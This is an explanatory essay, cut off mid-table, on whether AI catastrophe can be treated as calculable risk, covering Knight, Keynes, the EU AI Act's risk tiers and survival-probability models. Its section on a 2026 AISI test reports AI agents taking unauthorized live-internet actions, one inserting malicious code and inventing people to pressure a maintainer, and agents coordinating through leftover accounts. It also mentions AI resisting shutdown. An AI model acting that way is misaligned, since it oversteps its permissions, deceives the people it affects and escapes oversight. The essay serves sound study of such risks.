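# AI danger as calculable risk or deep uncertainty, and how to use estimates of catastrophe

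## What do "risk", "uncertainty" and "deep uncertainty" mean?

"AI risk" usually refers to the harm that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might do, from bad medical advice to human extinction. A European roulette wheel has 37 pockets, so people can agree that the probability of any given number is 1 in 37. There is no similar set of outcomes to count for the probability that advanced AI causes human extinction this century. Some people give a number anyway, while others hold that no such number could mean what the roulette probability means.

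Economists had this dispute about investment and profit a hundred years ago, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. In the broad, everyday sense, a "risk" is any possible harm, whether or not anybody knows how probable it is. In the narrow sense, which goes back to the American economist Frank Knight, a risk is a possible harm whose outcomes people can list and whose probabilities they can calculate from data or a tested model.

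### Knight's three kinds of probability

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, argued that profit comes from uncertainty that firms cannot eliminate by pooling. In a perfectly competitive market, prices fall to the level of costs, leaving no profit. Knight argued that change alone cannot explain profit, because prices already reflect any change that everybody foresees. Hazards cannot explain it either if people know how often they occur. For example, a nearly constant share of bottles burst in champagne cellars, so the producer treats the breakage as a cost and passes it on to the buyer. Fire insurance does the same for buildings, because an insurer of thousands knows roughly how many will burn, even though nobody can tell which ones.

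To separate what firms can pool from what they can't, Knight distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. With a perfect die, one can calculate the chance of a six from the die itself, and it would be ridiculous to throw it a few hundred thousand times to check. Knight called this a priori probability and thought that businesses almost never encounter it.

The chance that a building will burn, by contrast, has to be found by counting fires, because no general principle gives the share of buildings that burn in a year. The result, a statistical probability, describes a group of cases, and its reliability depends on how well those cases are grouped. Knight repeats a textbook warning about American soldiers in the Philippines, who died at a lower rate than the general population of the United States. The lower rate did not mean that the islands were healthier, because the general population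 included people of ages and occupations that no army recruits. The group of past cases chosen for counting is now known as a reference class, and much of the later argument about AI concerns whether a good one exists.

Knight's example of the third kind is a manufacturer considering expanding his factory. He calculates what he can, but in the end he relies on judgement, and his situation is so unusual that he cannot find enough similar cases to count. Knight called the result an estimate and wrote that in such cases there is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances". In the next chapter, he used "risk" for what people can measure and reserved "uncertainty" for what they cannot.

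People usually quote only that much, but his own text is more hedged. He observed that business people put numbers on the third kind all the time, and even estimate how far to trust their own estimates. He was content to call such a number a "subjective" probability, but objected to reading it as an objective fact about the world.

Knight also thought the boundary was a matter of degree. People can always form a class if they are loose enough about what counts as similar. Someone could count how many factory extensions have paid off, although Knight found it hard to imagine anyone acting on the answer. Someone could also count how often the manufacturer's judgement has been right on questions of this sort. Knight believed that an astounding number of decisions rest on this second kind of count, usually an informal one.

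Knight held that for a single case considered alone, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the practical advantage of a known frequency is that losses even out over many cases. This is hard to reconcile with the importance now given to the distinction. He added that a sensible person hardly ever treats a case as wholly isolated, except when a decision stakes someone's whole fortune or life, and human extinction would be a case of that kind for everyone at once.

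### Keynes on what nobody can calculate

The British economist John Maynard Keynes drew a similar distinction in 1921, the year of Knight's book. For him, a probability was a relation between evidence and a conclusion, the degree of belief that the evidence makes reasonable. He argued that only some probabilities have a numerical value. Others can only be ranked as higher or lower. If a thunderstorm breaks over someone out for a walk, their chance of reaching home alive falls, but not by any definite amount. Some probabilities can't even be ranked. Keynes thought that when the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than not, less likely than not, nor exactly as likely as not, and that the walker can reasonably decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

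Keynes illustrated this with an English court case. A woman had reached the last 50 in a beauty contest with 12 prizes, lost her chance to compete for them, and sued. The defence argued that her chance was incalculable because it depended on one man's taste. The appeal court still allowed her damages, and one judge remarked that the average chance was about one in four. Keynes did not object to the outcome, but he saw that the court could get a number only by ignoring part of what it knew, such as her having come first in her district.

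Keynes (1937), in *The General Theory of Employment*, applied the idea to economic life and gave examples with different degrees of uncertainty. In his sense, roulette is not uncertain, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the date at which a new invention becomes obsolete are fully uncertain. He wrote that there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever" about such matters.

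Keynes thought that people still have to make decisions, so they act as if they had added up the advantages and disadvantages, each multiplied by its probability. In his view, they mostly assume that the present is a good guide to the future, trust that current prices and opinions sum up the prospects correctly, and copy everyone else. Opinions with so little basis can hold for years and then change violently. Dow (2019), in *Risk and uncertainty*, reads Keynes as treating quantifiable risk as the special case and uncertainty, in varying degrees, as the normal condition of human knowledge.

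### Three things "probability" can mean

Knight and Keynes used the word "probability" differently, so they were not denying quite the same thing, though people tend to cite them together as if they had made the same point. The word has at least three meanings in use, and "nobody can calculate the probability" is a different claim under each.

A probability can be a frequency, the share of cases in some group in which a thing happens. In this sense, a probability is incalculable when no suitable group of past cases exists. Extinction by AI has no direct past cases, because it has never happened and there is no record of other worlds that built advanced AI. Whether a looser class could stand in, such as earlier dangerous technologies or the extinctions of other species, depends on how much similarity one requires.

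A probability can also come from a tested model. Engineers can estimate how likely a bridge of a new design is to fail before one has been built, because the steel and the equations have been tested many times elsewhere. A weather service can test its model by checking how often rain followed its forecasts of a 70 per cent chance of rain. The 1 in 37 for roulette also comes from a model, which assumes equal pockets and a fair spin. So the lack of a recorded frequency isn't enough to show that an event's probability can't be calculated. It must also be true that nobody has a model of how the event would come about whose results have survived testing, and further research could change that.

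A probability can also be a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. Someone with a credence of 10 per cent in an event would regard odds of nine to one against it as a fair bet. Almost anyone will come up with a credence if pressed, so it is strange to say that "nobody can calculate it" in this sense. A critic who says so may mean that the evidence does not favour one number over nearby numbers, or that the person has no definite degree of belief and is making one up on the spot. Some philosophers and statisticians reply that a rational person always has a credence to act on, which would make the distinction between risk and uncertainty unsound.

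Knight's denial applies to probabilities based on frequencies and models, not to credences, which are personal degrees of belief. Keynes went further. He treated probability as a degree of rational belief and denied that reason can always put a number on it. Someone who says "nobody can calculate the chance that AI will cause extinction" and someone who answers "mine is 5 per cent" therefore do not necessarily contradict each other. The first may mean that there is no frequency or tested model to calculate from, and the second may agree but be reporting a credence.

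### Chance and ignorance

Statisticians and engineers also distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Further study may reduce epistemic uncertainty but does not reduce aleatoric uncertainty.

An example from Knight shows the difference, although he did not use those terms. Two men bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. One knows only that the urn holds red and black balls, while the other knows that there are three red balls for every black one. The second man puts the chance of red at 75 per cent and is uncertain only about the draw. The first man is also uncertain about the mixture, so if he has to bet, he can only treat the colours as equally likely. Counting the balls would tell him the mixture, but the draw would still be random.

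Knight saw that this line depends on how much a person knows. Someone who knew everything about the balls and the hand that draws them would be certain of the result and need no probability. He was inclined to think that some indeterminacy is real, but conceded that he could not prove it.

Uncertainty can be epistemic, meaning that it comes from ignorance rather than chance, and still be calculable. When a dealer lays a card from a shuffled pack face down on the table, it already is or is not an ace. The players simply don't know which, yet the probability is exactly 1 in 13. The next toss of a bent coin, by contrast, is a matter of chance, but nobody knows the probability of heads until somebody has tossed the coin many times. Uncertainty about extinction from AI looks mostly epistemic, since people do not know how systems far more capable than today's would behave or how governments and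 companies would respond, although chance would play some part. That alone does not show whether anyone can give a well-founded probability of extinction.

### A ladder of uncertainty

A different ordering goes by how much people know about the outcomes and their probabilities.

1. The outcomes and their probabilities are both known. A child who rolls a die in a board game can name the six results and the chance of each. This is risk in the narrow sense.
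2. The outcomes are known, but there is no sound basis for giving them probabilities. A woman asks a colleague to leave a steady job and open a bakery with her. The colleague will say yes or no, and nobody has a record of how she answers such proposals. The usual name for this is Knightian uncertainty.
3. Nobody can list all the outcomes. Parents who wonder what work their newborn will do at forty cannot write out the possibilities, because some of the jobs do not exist yet. This is state-space uncertainty, which other writers call radical uncertainty, deep ambiguity or "unknown unknowns".

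Knight also briefly mentioned the third level in his book. After listing how people differ in foresight and confidence, he added that some events are "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.

Deep uncertainty can always be turned into uncertainty by adding "something else" to the list of possible outcomes. That completes the list on paper, but people can do very little to estimate or prepare for an unspecified outcome. A single question can also involve both uncertainty and deep uncertainty. "Will AI cause human extinction this century?" has exactly two answers, but nobody can be sure of having listed all the ways it might happen.

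"Deep uncertainty" is the broadest of these terms, and it comes from policy analysis. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, were looking for ways to judge policies by their effects many decades ahead. They speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

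- the right conceptual model of the forces that will shape the future;
- the probability distributions for the key variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Under this definition, disagreement is enough to create deep uncertainty. Two camps of experts may each have a firm estimate, but a decision-maker who has to choose between them still faces deep uncertainty. The last item concerns how to value outcomes, not how probable they are. People who agree about what will happen can still disagree about whether it is good, so Lempert and colleagues scored the same set of futures on four different measures in their worked example on global sustainable development. They also warned that the long-term future may depend on forces that are hard to imagine from today's experience, which is the kind of uncertainty on the third rung. Their remedy, robust decision making, looks for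 policies that do acceptably across many possible futures.

Disaster Risk Gateway's online definition, *(Deep) Uncertainty*, gives a later version, from 2019, that covers a system's surroundings, its workings and boundaries, and its outcomes and their relative importance. This version no longer mentions probabilities separately. People would still disagree about values even if everyone knew the odds. If we leave those disagreements aside, deep uncertainty means that analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the list of outcomes.

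### "Catastrophic" and "existential"

Two adjectives often come before "risk" in debates about AI. "Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. It usually means deaths or damage on a very large scale, including disasters from which societies would recover. "Existential" means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become, for instance because people lose control over their own future and never regain it. On these usual meanings each category contains the next, which fixes the order of their probabilities over any given period:

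P(extinction) ≤ P(existential catastrophe) ≤ P(catastrophe)

Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 2 per cent may hold the same view as someone who puts the chance of any AI catastrophe at 10 per cent.

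## Does calling an AI danger a "risk" imply that its probability can be calculated?

Calling a harm a "risk" in the broad sense implies nothing about its probability. Lawmakers use the word more technically. The European Union's AI Act sorts AI systems by "risk", and other governments, including Australia's, have taken steps towards the same model. If a risk by definition has a calculable probability, and nobody can calculate the probability of the worst harms from AI, then lawmakers have put those harms in the wrong category.

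Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, argues that they have. Her paper is a preprint from July 2025, so it had not gone through peer review. She does not number her steps, but they come to this:

1. In regulation, risk means probability multiplied by impact.
2. People who call a harm a risk also assume that they have some control over the future.
3. Nobody has yet seen the effects of some AI systems, and nobody can calculate how likely those effects are.
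4. "Risk" is therefore the wrong word for what these systems might do.
5. Regulators who use the word anyway make their choices look more objective than they are.

Fry builds on two scholars of regulation. One is Julia Black, whose chapter *The role of risk in regulatory processes* (Black, 2010), in the *Oxford Handbook of Regulation*, gave Fry most of her vocabulary. On Fry's account, Black thinks people can contest the conventional idea of risk at several points. Somebody has to decide which outcomes are undesirable. Harms as different as poverty and biodiversity loss have no common measure. Regulators also often don't know whether their rules affect the harm. Here Black distinguishes known knowns, which people can quantify, from known unknowns and unknown unknowns.

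Fry takes the history in this argument from Weimer's *The Origins of “Risk” as an Idea and the Future of Risk Regulation* (2017). As Fry reads her, Weimer holds that multiplying probability by impact suits mechanical problems, where engineers know what they want a machine to do and can measure how reliable each part is. The belief that people can and must control risks belongs to industrial societies, whose technology also creates new dangers that nobody can measure. Fry adds the conclusion that regulators should not call such dangers risks.

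### Definitions with and without a probability

Whether risk means probability multiplied by impact depends on the definition. The AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, comes close by defining risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. The wording comes from product safety. *Risk*, a glossary entry by the EU's railway agency (ERA), quotes almost the same sentence from the EU's 2023 general product safety regulation. According to *Risk Management under the AI Act*, a guide by the software vendor Matrix Requirements, the Commission first thought a definition unnecessary because EU product law already had one.

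Even this definition doesn't establish that a risk's probability can be calculated, as Fry's argument requires. It describes risk as a "combination" of probability and severity but gives no formula. The European Parliament's negotiating text, which Digital Policy Alert reproduces, added a definition of "significant risk" that combined severity, intensity, probability, duration and the people affected, also without a rule for weighing them. The definition of risk also leaves open which kind of probability is meant. If a credence counts, a developer can supply a probability without calculating anything. Fry therefore has to assume that only probabilities based on frequencies or tested models count.

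Other bodies leave probability out of their definitions of risk. ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general standard on risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Its notes mention likelihood but allow people to judge it subjectively and describe it in words. The glossary of the Society for Risk Analysis, an international association of risk researchers, separates definitions of risk from ways of measuring it. It offers several definitions, such as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence, and lists the combination of probability and severity among the measures.

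The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven has argued for removing probability from the definition of risk, because a probability alone may not show how much knowledge supports it. He defines risk as the consequences of an activity and the uncertainty about them, and treats probability as one tool for describing that uncertainty. Two engineers might both put the chance that a dam fails at 1 in 1,000, one from decades of records on similar dams and the other from a guess. If risk is just probability and severity, they have described the same risk. Aven would have them report the strength of their knowledge as well. Under his definition, a danger is still a risk when its probability can't be calculated.

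Usage among sociologists also counts against Fry. Weimer's footnotes cite Ulrich Beck, who popularized the phrase "risk society", and a later literature on "uncertain risks", a phrase that would be a contradiction if a risk had to have a known probability. In a passage quoted in Trellis' *Social roots of risk*, Beck says that as people's technical options increase, so "grows the incalculability of their consequences". He considered this incalculability the distinguishing feature of modern risks, and still called them risks.

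The fullest legal treatment is Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She agrees with Fry that formal risk analysis multiplies a likelihood by a measurable harm, and that harms which are easy to measure tend to take precedence as a result. She also writes that "not all risks are quantifiable" and that some institutions take the unquantifiable ones seriously. Kaminski finds at least four models of risk regulation:

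- the heavily quantitative assessment that American agencies developed between the 1960s and the 1980s;
- the model of America's National Environmental Policy Act, which treats risk regulation as a form of democratic oversight;
- a British version, in which regulators spend their time and enforcement powers where the risks are greatest;
- enterprise risk management, as in the voluntary AI framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

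Of these, only the American agencies' approach centres on calculation. The British version needs some ranking of firms or activities, which a regulator can produce with rough scores. Black and Baldwin (2010), in *Really Responsive Risk‐Based Regulation*, describe the ideal form of such regulation as a systematic way to direct a regulator's resources to the highest risks.

Some rules, though, do use "risk" in a way that requires officials to estimate a probability. Budish (2021), in *AI's Risky Business*, quotes a framework for regulating AI that the White House budget office proposed in January 2020. Under it, agencies were to use a risk-based approach to identify unacceptable harms, including any harm with "expected costs greater than expected benefits". An expected cost is a cost multiplied by its probability, so an agency could not apply that test without a probability for every harm.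 The framework did not explain how to get one. Budish also looked at 35 prominent sets of AI principles and some newer documents. Nearly a third made risk central, and none adequately explained how to define and measure it under uncertainty.

### Does the word assume control?

Kaminski's history of the concept gives some support to the idea that risk implies control. Risk in the modern sense seems to have emerged in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries and developed alongside insurance. She writes that people avoid a danger at all costs, whereas they take a risk for some benefit. That control is limited, since a merchant who insured a cargo could decide whether to send the ship but had no power over the storm. On this reading, the word fits AI well, because people decide to train and release each system. It fits earthquakes less well, yet people talk about earthquake risk without confusion.

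A better version of Fry's point is that the word "risk" makes a harm sound manageable. Kaminski borrows the term "techno-correctionist" from the legal scholar Jessica Eaglin for regulators who assume that people will use a technology and look for ways to fix it. They seldom ask whether it would be better not to use it. Kaminski thinks lawmakers who choose risk regulation for AI take this stance "knowingly or not".

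But this is only a tendency, and Kaminski gives counterexamples. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a new medicine off the market until it judges the medicine safe enough, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission treats reactors the same way. Both agencies practise risk regulation that starts from a ban. Kaminski also considers the precautionary principle one way of handling risks. The principle has no agreed definition, but it tells policymakers to try to prevent serious harms even while the science is uncertain.

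### Naming an unknown unknown

Fry argues that nobody knows the effects of some AI systems, mainly frontier models, the general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. She says people are uncertain about what these models will do, to whom, and how likely any of it is. Her example is ChaosGPT, an autonomous agent that a developer ran on GPT-4 a month after OpenAI launched the model in 2023, with the aim of destroying humanity. By Fry's account, the agent found research on nuclear weapons, recruited other AI systems and posted tweets to win people over, but failed. She also mentions AI systems that resist being shut down, manipulate the public, fall into the hands of malicious people or help authoritarian governments with mass surveillance. She writes that these examples illustrate that AI presents "unknown unknowns", harms that may even be inconceivable.

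Fry has conceived of these harms, since she describes them. A harm that can be described is a known outcome, and if nobody can say how probable it is, it falls under Knightian uncertainty. The scheme Fry takes from Black puts such harms among the known unknowns, which she glosses as "uncertainties". ChaosGPT is an especially odd example, since its developer had specified the bad outcome in advance.

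Fry could answer that she has named only broad categories, and that nobody has listed every way of "manipulating the public". That leaves some state-space uncertainty within each named catastrophe, but does not make the catastrophes themselves unknown.

Most of her argument still holds after the label is corrected, because a known harm with no calculable probability is still not a risk in the narrow sense. The correction matters more for what regulators can do. They can require a developer to test whether a model resists being shut down, and they can ban a use they have thought of, but they can't do either for a harm nobody has imagined.

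Fry says less about why the probabilities should be incalculable. Her main reason is that there has not been enough time to work out which systems cause which harms. That will be a good reason for some harms, but for others it will apply only for now. Kaminski notes that crashes and wrong doses of medicine may be fairly easy to quantify, while harms to dignity or autonomy are not.

People who agree that AI's dangers can't be calculated may still disagree about what regulators should do. Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, starts from nearly the same premise as Fry. She argues that managing risks differs substantially from managing under uncertainty, and that rules based on risk management can't prevent harms that nobody could have foreseen. She concludes that some harm is inevitable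 while society learns, and she prefers rules for specific uses to generic ones. Fry concludes that the law takes too few harms seriously and that the people most affected should have more say.

Giving up the word "risk" could also backfire. If lawmakers reserved it for harms whose probability can be calculated, a law requiring companies to assess and reduce risks would leave out the harms that worry Fry most. Kaminski cites the legal scholar Daniel Farber's observation that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks on the ground that such risks were impossible to quantify. Fry could fairly take this as evidence of what happens when officials equate risk with calculable risk. But she wants governments to make catastrophes less likely, and the broad sense of the word serves that aim better.

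### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The Act has four tiers, usually called unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Fry's examples of unacceptable practices, which the Act bans, include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, and inferring people's emotions at work or school except for medical or safety reasons. Fry's list of high-risk systems includes those used in critical infrastructure, education, hiring, law enforcement, border control and the courts, which must pass an assessment before they go on sale. Limited-risk systems have lighter transparency duties. Nearly everything else is minimal risk. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risks and gives spam filters and computer games as examples.

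The Act defines risk by probability and severity, but its tiers look much more like lists than the result of estimating both for each use. According to Budish, the Commission's 2021 proposal named eight areas of high-risk use and let the Commission add uses within those areas if they posed a risk at least as great as the uses already there. To compare them, the Commission was to consider factors such as whether a system had already caused harm, how many people it might affect and whether the harm was reversible. This is ranking without numbers, which Keynes thought was often the most that the evidence allows. In *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights*, Grozdanovski and De Cooman go further, arguing that empirical knowledge played a relatively small part in the Act's design and that the AI risks it regulates diverge from the established ones.

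Fry complains that it is unclear how anyone means to calculate the probabilities, but later she too observes that "high-risk" is simply a category of systems that perform certain functions in certain contexts. If the tiers are lists, lawmakers did not attempt an impossible calculation when they drew them up, and her complaint about probabilities does not apply to the tiers. Her complaint about objectivity becomes stronger, because the Act defines risk in the language of measurement but lawmakers placed uses in tiers by political judgement. A reader who knew only the definition could easily mistake the tiers for the result of a measurement.

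The lists are at least public, and anyone can see that social scoring is on one and spam filtering isn't. A legislature can also draw up a list without knowing the odds of harm. It can ban a practice because the harm would be grave or because the practice violates a right, however often the harm occurs. In this respect the tiers work better under Knightian uncertainty than Fry allows.

The Act does require probability estimates for individual products. Fry reports that the provider of a high-risk system must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and estimate how likely they are, both in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Kaminski quotes a clause from the draft that required testing against "preliminarily defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", and asks how anyone could apply it to privacy or dignity. A company that sells software for screening job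 applicants can count how often the software rejects qualified people, but it would struggle to say what probability of an affront to dignity is acceptable. A project involving Carnegie Mellon University, *Operationalizing ‘Risk’ as a Legal and Computational Concept under the EU AI Act*, treats this as a central puzzle of the law, since the word "risk" implies quantification while fundamental rights call for a qualitative view. Fry's first premise is strongest here, because providers must give an estimate that they may have no good way to make.

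A list cannot cover a use that nobody foresaw. Rangone and Megale warn in *Risks Without Rights* that classifying risks in advance may make the Act obsolete, and they think the spread of large language models has already shown this. A language model has no single use to look up, since the same model can write a poem or sift job applications. Lawmakers therefore added a separate category for general-purpose models during the negotiations, and it now has its own code of practice. Ebers (2024) considers that category inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*.

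### Choosing which harms count

Fry also claims, separately from her point about calculation, that deciding which harms count as risks, and which of them matter most, is a value judgement, and that the Act's tiers reflect the priorities of people with power. The idea predates the Act. *Risk and Culture* (2016), a chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Risk Studies*, recounts Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky's argument that bias shapes which dangers people choose to worry about. In *Risk-based regulation*, Black (2010) studied eleven regulators in four countries and found that their frameworks contained choices about which types and levels of risk to tolerate.

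This claim doesn't depend on the one about calculability. Even if the EU knew the exact probability of every harm from AI, officials would still have to decide whether a wrongful arrest is worse than a hundred unfair job rejections. Some of the best evidence for the claim comes from fields with plenty of data. Fry cites research on food inspection in France, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. All four worked under the same EU rules and could draw on the same microbiology, but they scored risks by very different methods and reached different results. Kaminski's example is carcinogens in food. American regulators had to infer the danger to people from animal studies and settled on a conversion factor of one hundred, which was a policy decision expressed as a number. She quotes the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for this, the "science charade".

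Fry's best example of a neglected harm is also calculable. She describes a search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that returned a disproportionate number of pictures of black women, and objects to a scheme that would treat this as minimal risk. Anyone could repeat the search a thousand times and count how often this happens. But her objection is that the law gives the harm too little weight, and a more exact frequency would not answer that.

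The two claims are related because good data limit what an official can credibly say. Where data are missing, the official's values decide more of the outcome and outsiders find it harder to object. But one can accept the claim about values while thinking every relevant probability can be calculated. Leufer and Hidvegi, in *The Pitfalls of the European Union’s Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking*, criticize the Act on human rights grounds for moving away from a rights-based approach.

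Budish would keep the word "risk" but have governments assess AI risks qualitatively, through open argument among the people affected. He thinks that quantification gives false certainty about a technology that changes quickly and works differently in different places. He admits that the results of qualitative assessment would be less predictable. That would make work harder for programmers, who have to turn a rule about fairness into code.

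## Which AI harms resist calculation, and why?

Fry's claim that nobody can calculate the effects of frontier AI covers harms about which people know very different amounts. The police have seen email fraud many times, whether or not a language model wrote the emails. Nobody has yet seen humanity permanently lose control of its AI systems. Whether an analyst can calculate the probability of a harm depends on three conditions:

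- a reference class of similar past cases;
- a tested model of how the harm comes about;
- a complete list of the ways things could turn out.

An analyst can calculate a risk with either a reference class or a tested model, but the list of possible outcomes matters in both cases. The probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 100 per cent, so an analyst who overlooks one outcome assigns its probability to the others.

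Liver damage from new medicines meets all three conditions well enough. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that doctors already know what liver damage looks like and what it does to a patient. They only need to find out how often a given drug causes it at a given dose, which they can do by counting cases in trials. Medicine took more than a century to develop the standard diagnoses and reporting systems that make such counts possible, so a harm that nobody can calculate today may become calculable later.

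Some AI harms are already close to calculable. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, imagines a chatbot that gives wrong medical advice in 1 per cent of consultations, where the average liability claim costs $500,000. The expected cost is $5,000 per consultation if every piece of wrong advice leads to a claim. These figures are illustrative, but a hospital could measure the real ones.

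Even then, someone must decide what counts as one case. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that the same harm can look improbable or probable depending on how people define the event. Suppose a chatbot harms a user in one conversation in a million and holds 50 million conversations a day. Harm is improbable in any single conversation, yet the chatbot harms about 50 people a day.

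### Four harms compared

| Harm | Reference class | Tested causal model | Complete list of outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted cybercrime | Many past attacks, though AI changes the methods | Partial | Good for ordinary losses, poor for cascading failures |
| AI-assisted biological attack | Very few past attacks | For some steps only | Fair for known diseases, poor for new ones |
| Loss of control over AI systems | No case on a catastrophic scale | None | No |
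| Slow social damage | Many cases of the separate harms, none of the final collapse | None for how the harms combine | No |

Cybercrime comes closest to being calculable, because reported break-ins and insurance claims can be counted. But last year's count is a good guide to next year's only if attackers' methods stay much the same, and AI is changing them. Insurers also know less about the size of losses than about their number. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2023 review of cyber-insurance research that found few studies of how severe losses are and a near-total reliance on past observations. An insurer might therefore price coverage for ordinary ransomware reasonably well and still have no sound estimate for an attack that shuts down power grids and banks together.

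Biological attacks have been too rare to give a useful frequency, and AI assistance would make a future attack different from past ones. Analysts can still divide an attack into steps and study some of them. Carpenter and colleagues discuss an argument by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, that few people both know how to make a biological weapon and want to use one. AI could give the people who want to use one the skills to make it. Researchers can test whether a given model does this. In a 2024 RAND exercise, teams playing terrorists planned a biological attack, some with a language model's help, and the model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The exercise tested only planning with the models of the time, so it leaves open how much later, far more capable models would help, how much AI would help with the laboratory work, and how many people would attempt an attack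 at all.

For loss of control, people have tried to find a reference class anyway. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay critical of such forecasts, considers animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as candidates. It objects that none of these helps predict whether anybody will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. This objection is hard to answer. Biologists can count how many mammal species died out in a century, but none of those extinctions happened because a species built something more intelligent than itself.

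There is also no tested model of how people would lose control of AI. Researchers can observe AI systems in a laboratory, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that these observations are unlikely to show with certainty how the systems will behave in other environments, with users, or with one another. Someone who models a permanent loss of control can check parts of the model but, unlike a weather forecaster, can't check its final prediction in time to use what they learn.

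The risk of catastrophe from slow social damage is hard to calculate, even though many of the individual harms are easy to count. Most writers on existential risk have in mind what Kasirzadeh calls a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event that ends or cripples humanity. She contrasts this with an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which AI spreads misinformation, displaces workers, helps with surveillance and makes cyberattacks easier. Each harm is limited, but together they weaken institutions and markets until a modest shock causes a collapse from which civilization never recovers. Researchers can count lost jobs and false articles online, but they have no tested model of how these harms combine and no past collapse of this kind for comparison. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also depends on critical thresholds, which she leaves for other work to locate.

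An analyst who looks only for sudden disasters will miss part of the total. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this explicit by dividing the probability of an existential outcome in two:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a specified catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without it)

The second term includes the gradual, permanent loss of human power, which might happen without a recognizable day of catastrophe.

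### What a count from tests can show

AI systems have recently begun to misbehave in tests often enough that the incidents can be counted. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was comparing two simulated computer networks by having AI agents try to break into them. It ran the test 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 runs took unauthorized actions on the live internet, targeting real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

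Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2 per cent, but the rate varied widely between models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, out of 43 runs in which it took part (21 per cent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for one in 35 (3 per cent), and the other five models for none in 44. The rate at which AI agents do this therefore depends on which agents are counted.

The sample is also small. If the runs were independent, a standard 95 per cent interval around the overall rate would run from about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger than that because the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* notes that a cautious analyst may use the upper end of such an interval, while one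 who wants to avoid unnecessary regulation may use the lower end.

The test conditions were also unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible within the agent's limits, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

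The 8.2 per cent is therefore a rate of unauthorized actions under those test conditions. To estimate the probability of catastrophe from it, an analyst would also need to know how often agents in ordinary use meet similar conditions, how often their attempts succeed, how often a success leads to disaster, and how future models will differ. The tests measured none of these. They did show that the behaviour happens, which AISI says it had not expected to this extent. A developer can conclude that agents should have less internet access during tests without knowing the probability of extinction, and AISI has decided to restrict that access.

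### Four safeguards in a row

People who lack a frequency for a large question often divide it into smaller ones. In one model of this kind, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop anyone from building extremely powerful AI.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would lead to it.
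- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals don't lead it to destroy humanity.
- **Oversight:** AI with dangerous goals exists, but people reliably detect it and switch it off.

They treat these as layers of protection, like slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. AI destroys humanity only if all four layers fail. "Destroys" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and a state in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover political rule by AI systems that leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives.

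To find the probability of destruction, they ask how likely each layer is to fail, given that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given that) × P(no alignment, given both) × P(no oversight, given all three)

They compare this to tossing up to four coins that may be weighted. Humanity survives as soon as one coin lands heads, and AI destroys humanity only after four tails. If each coin is fair, the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25 per cent. If each layer has a 90 per cent chance of failing, it is 0.9 multiplied by itself four times, or about 66 per cent. Their other examples give different layers different chances of success:

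| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
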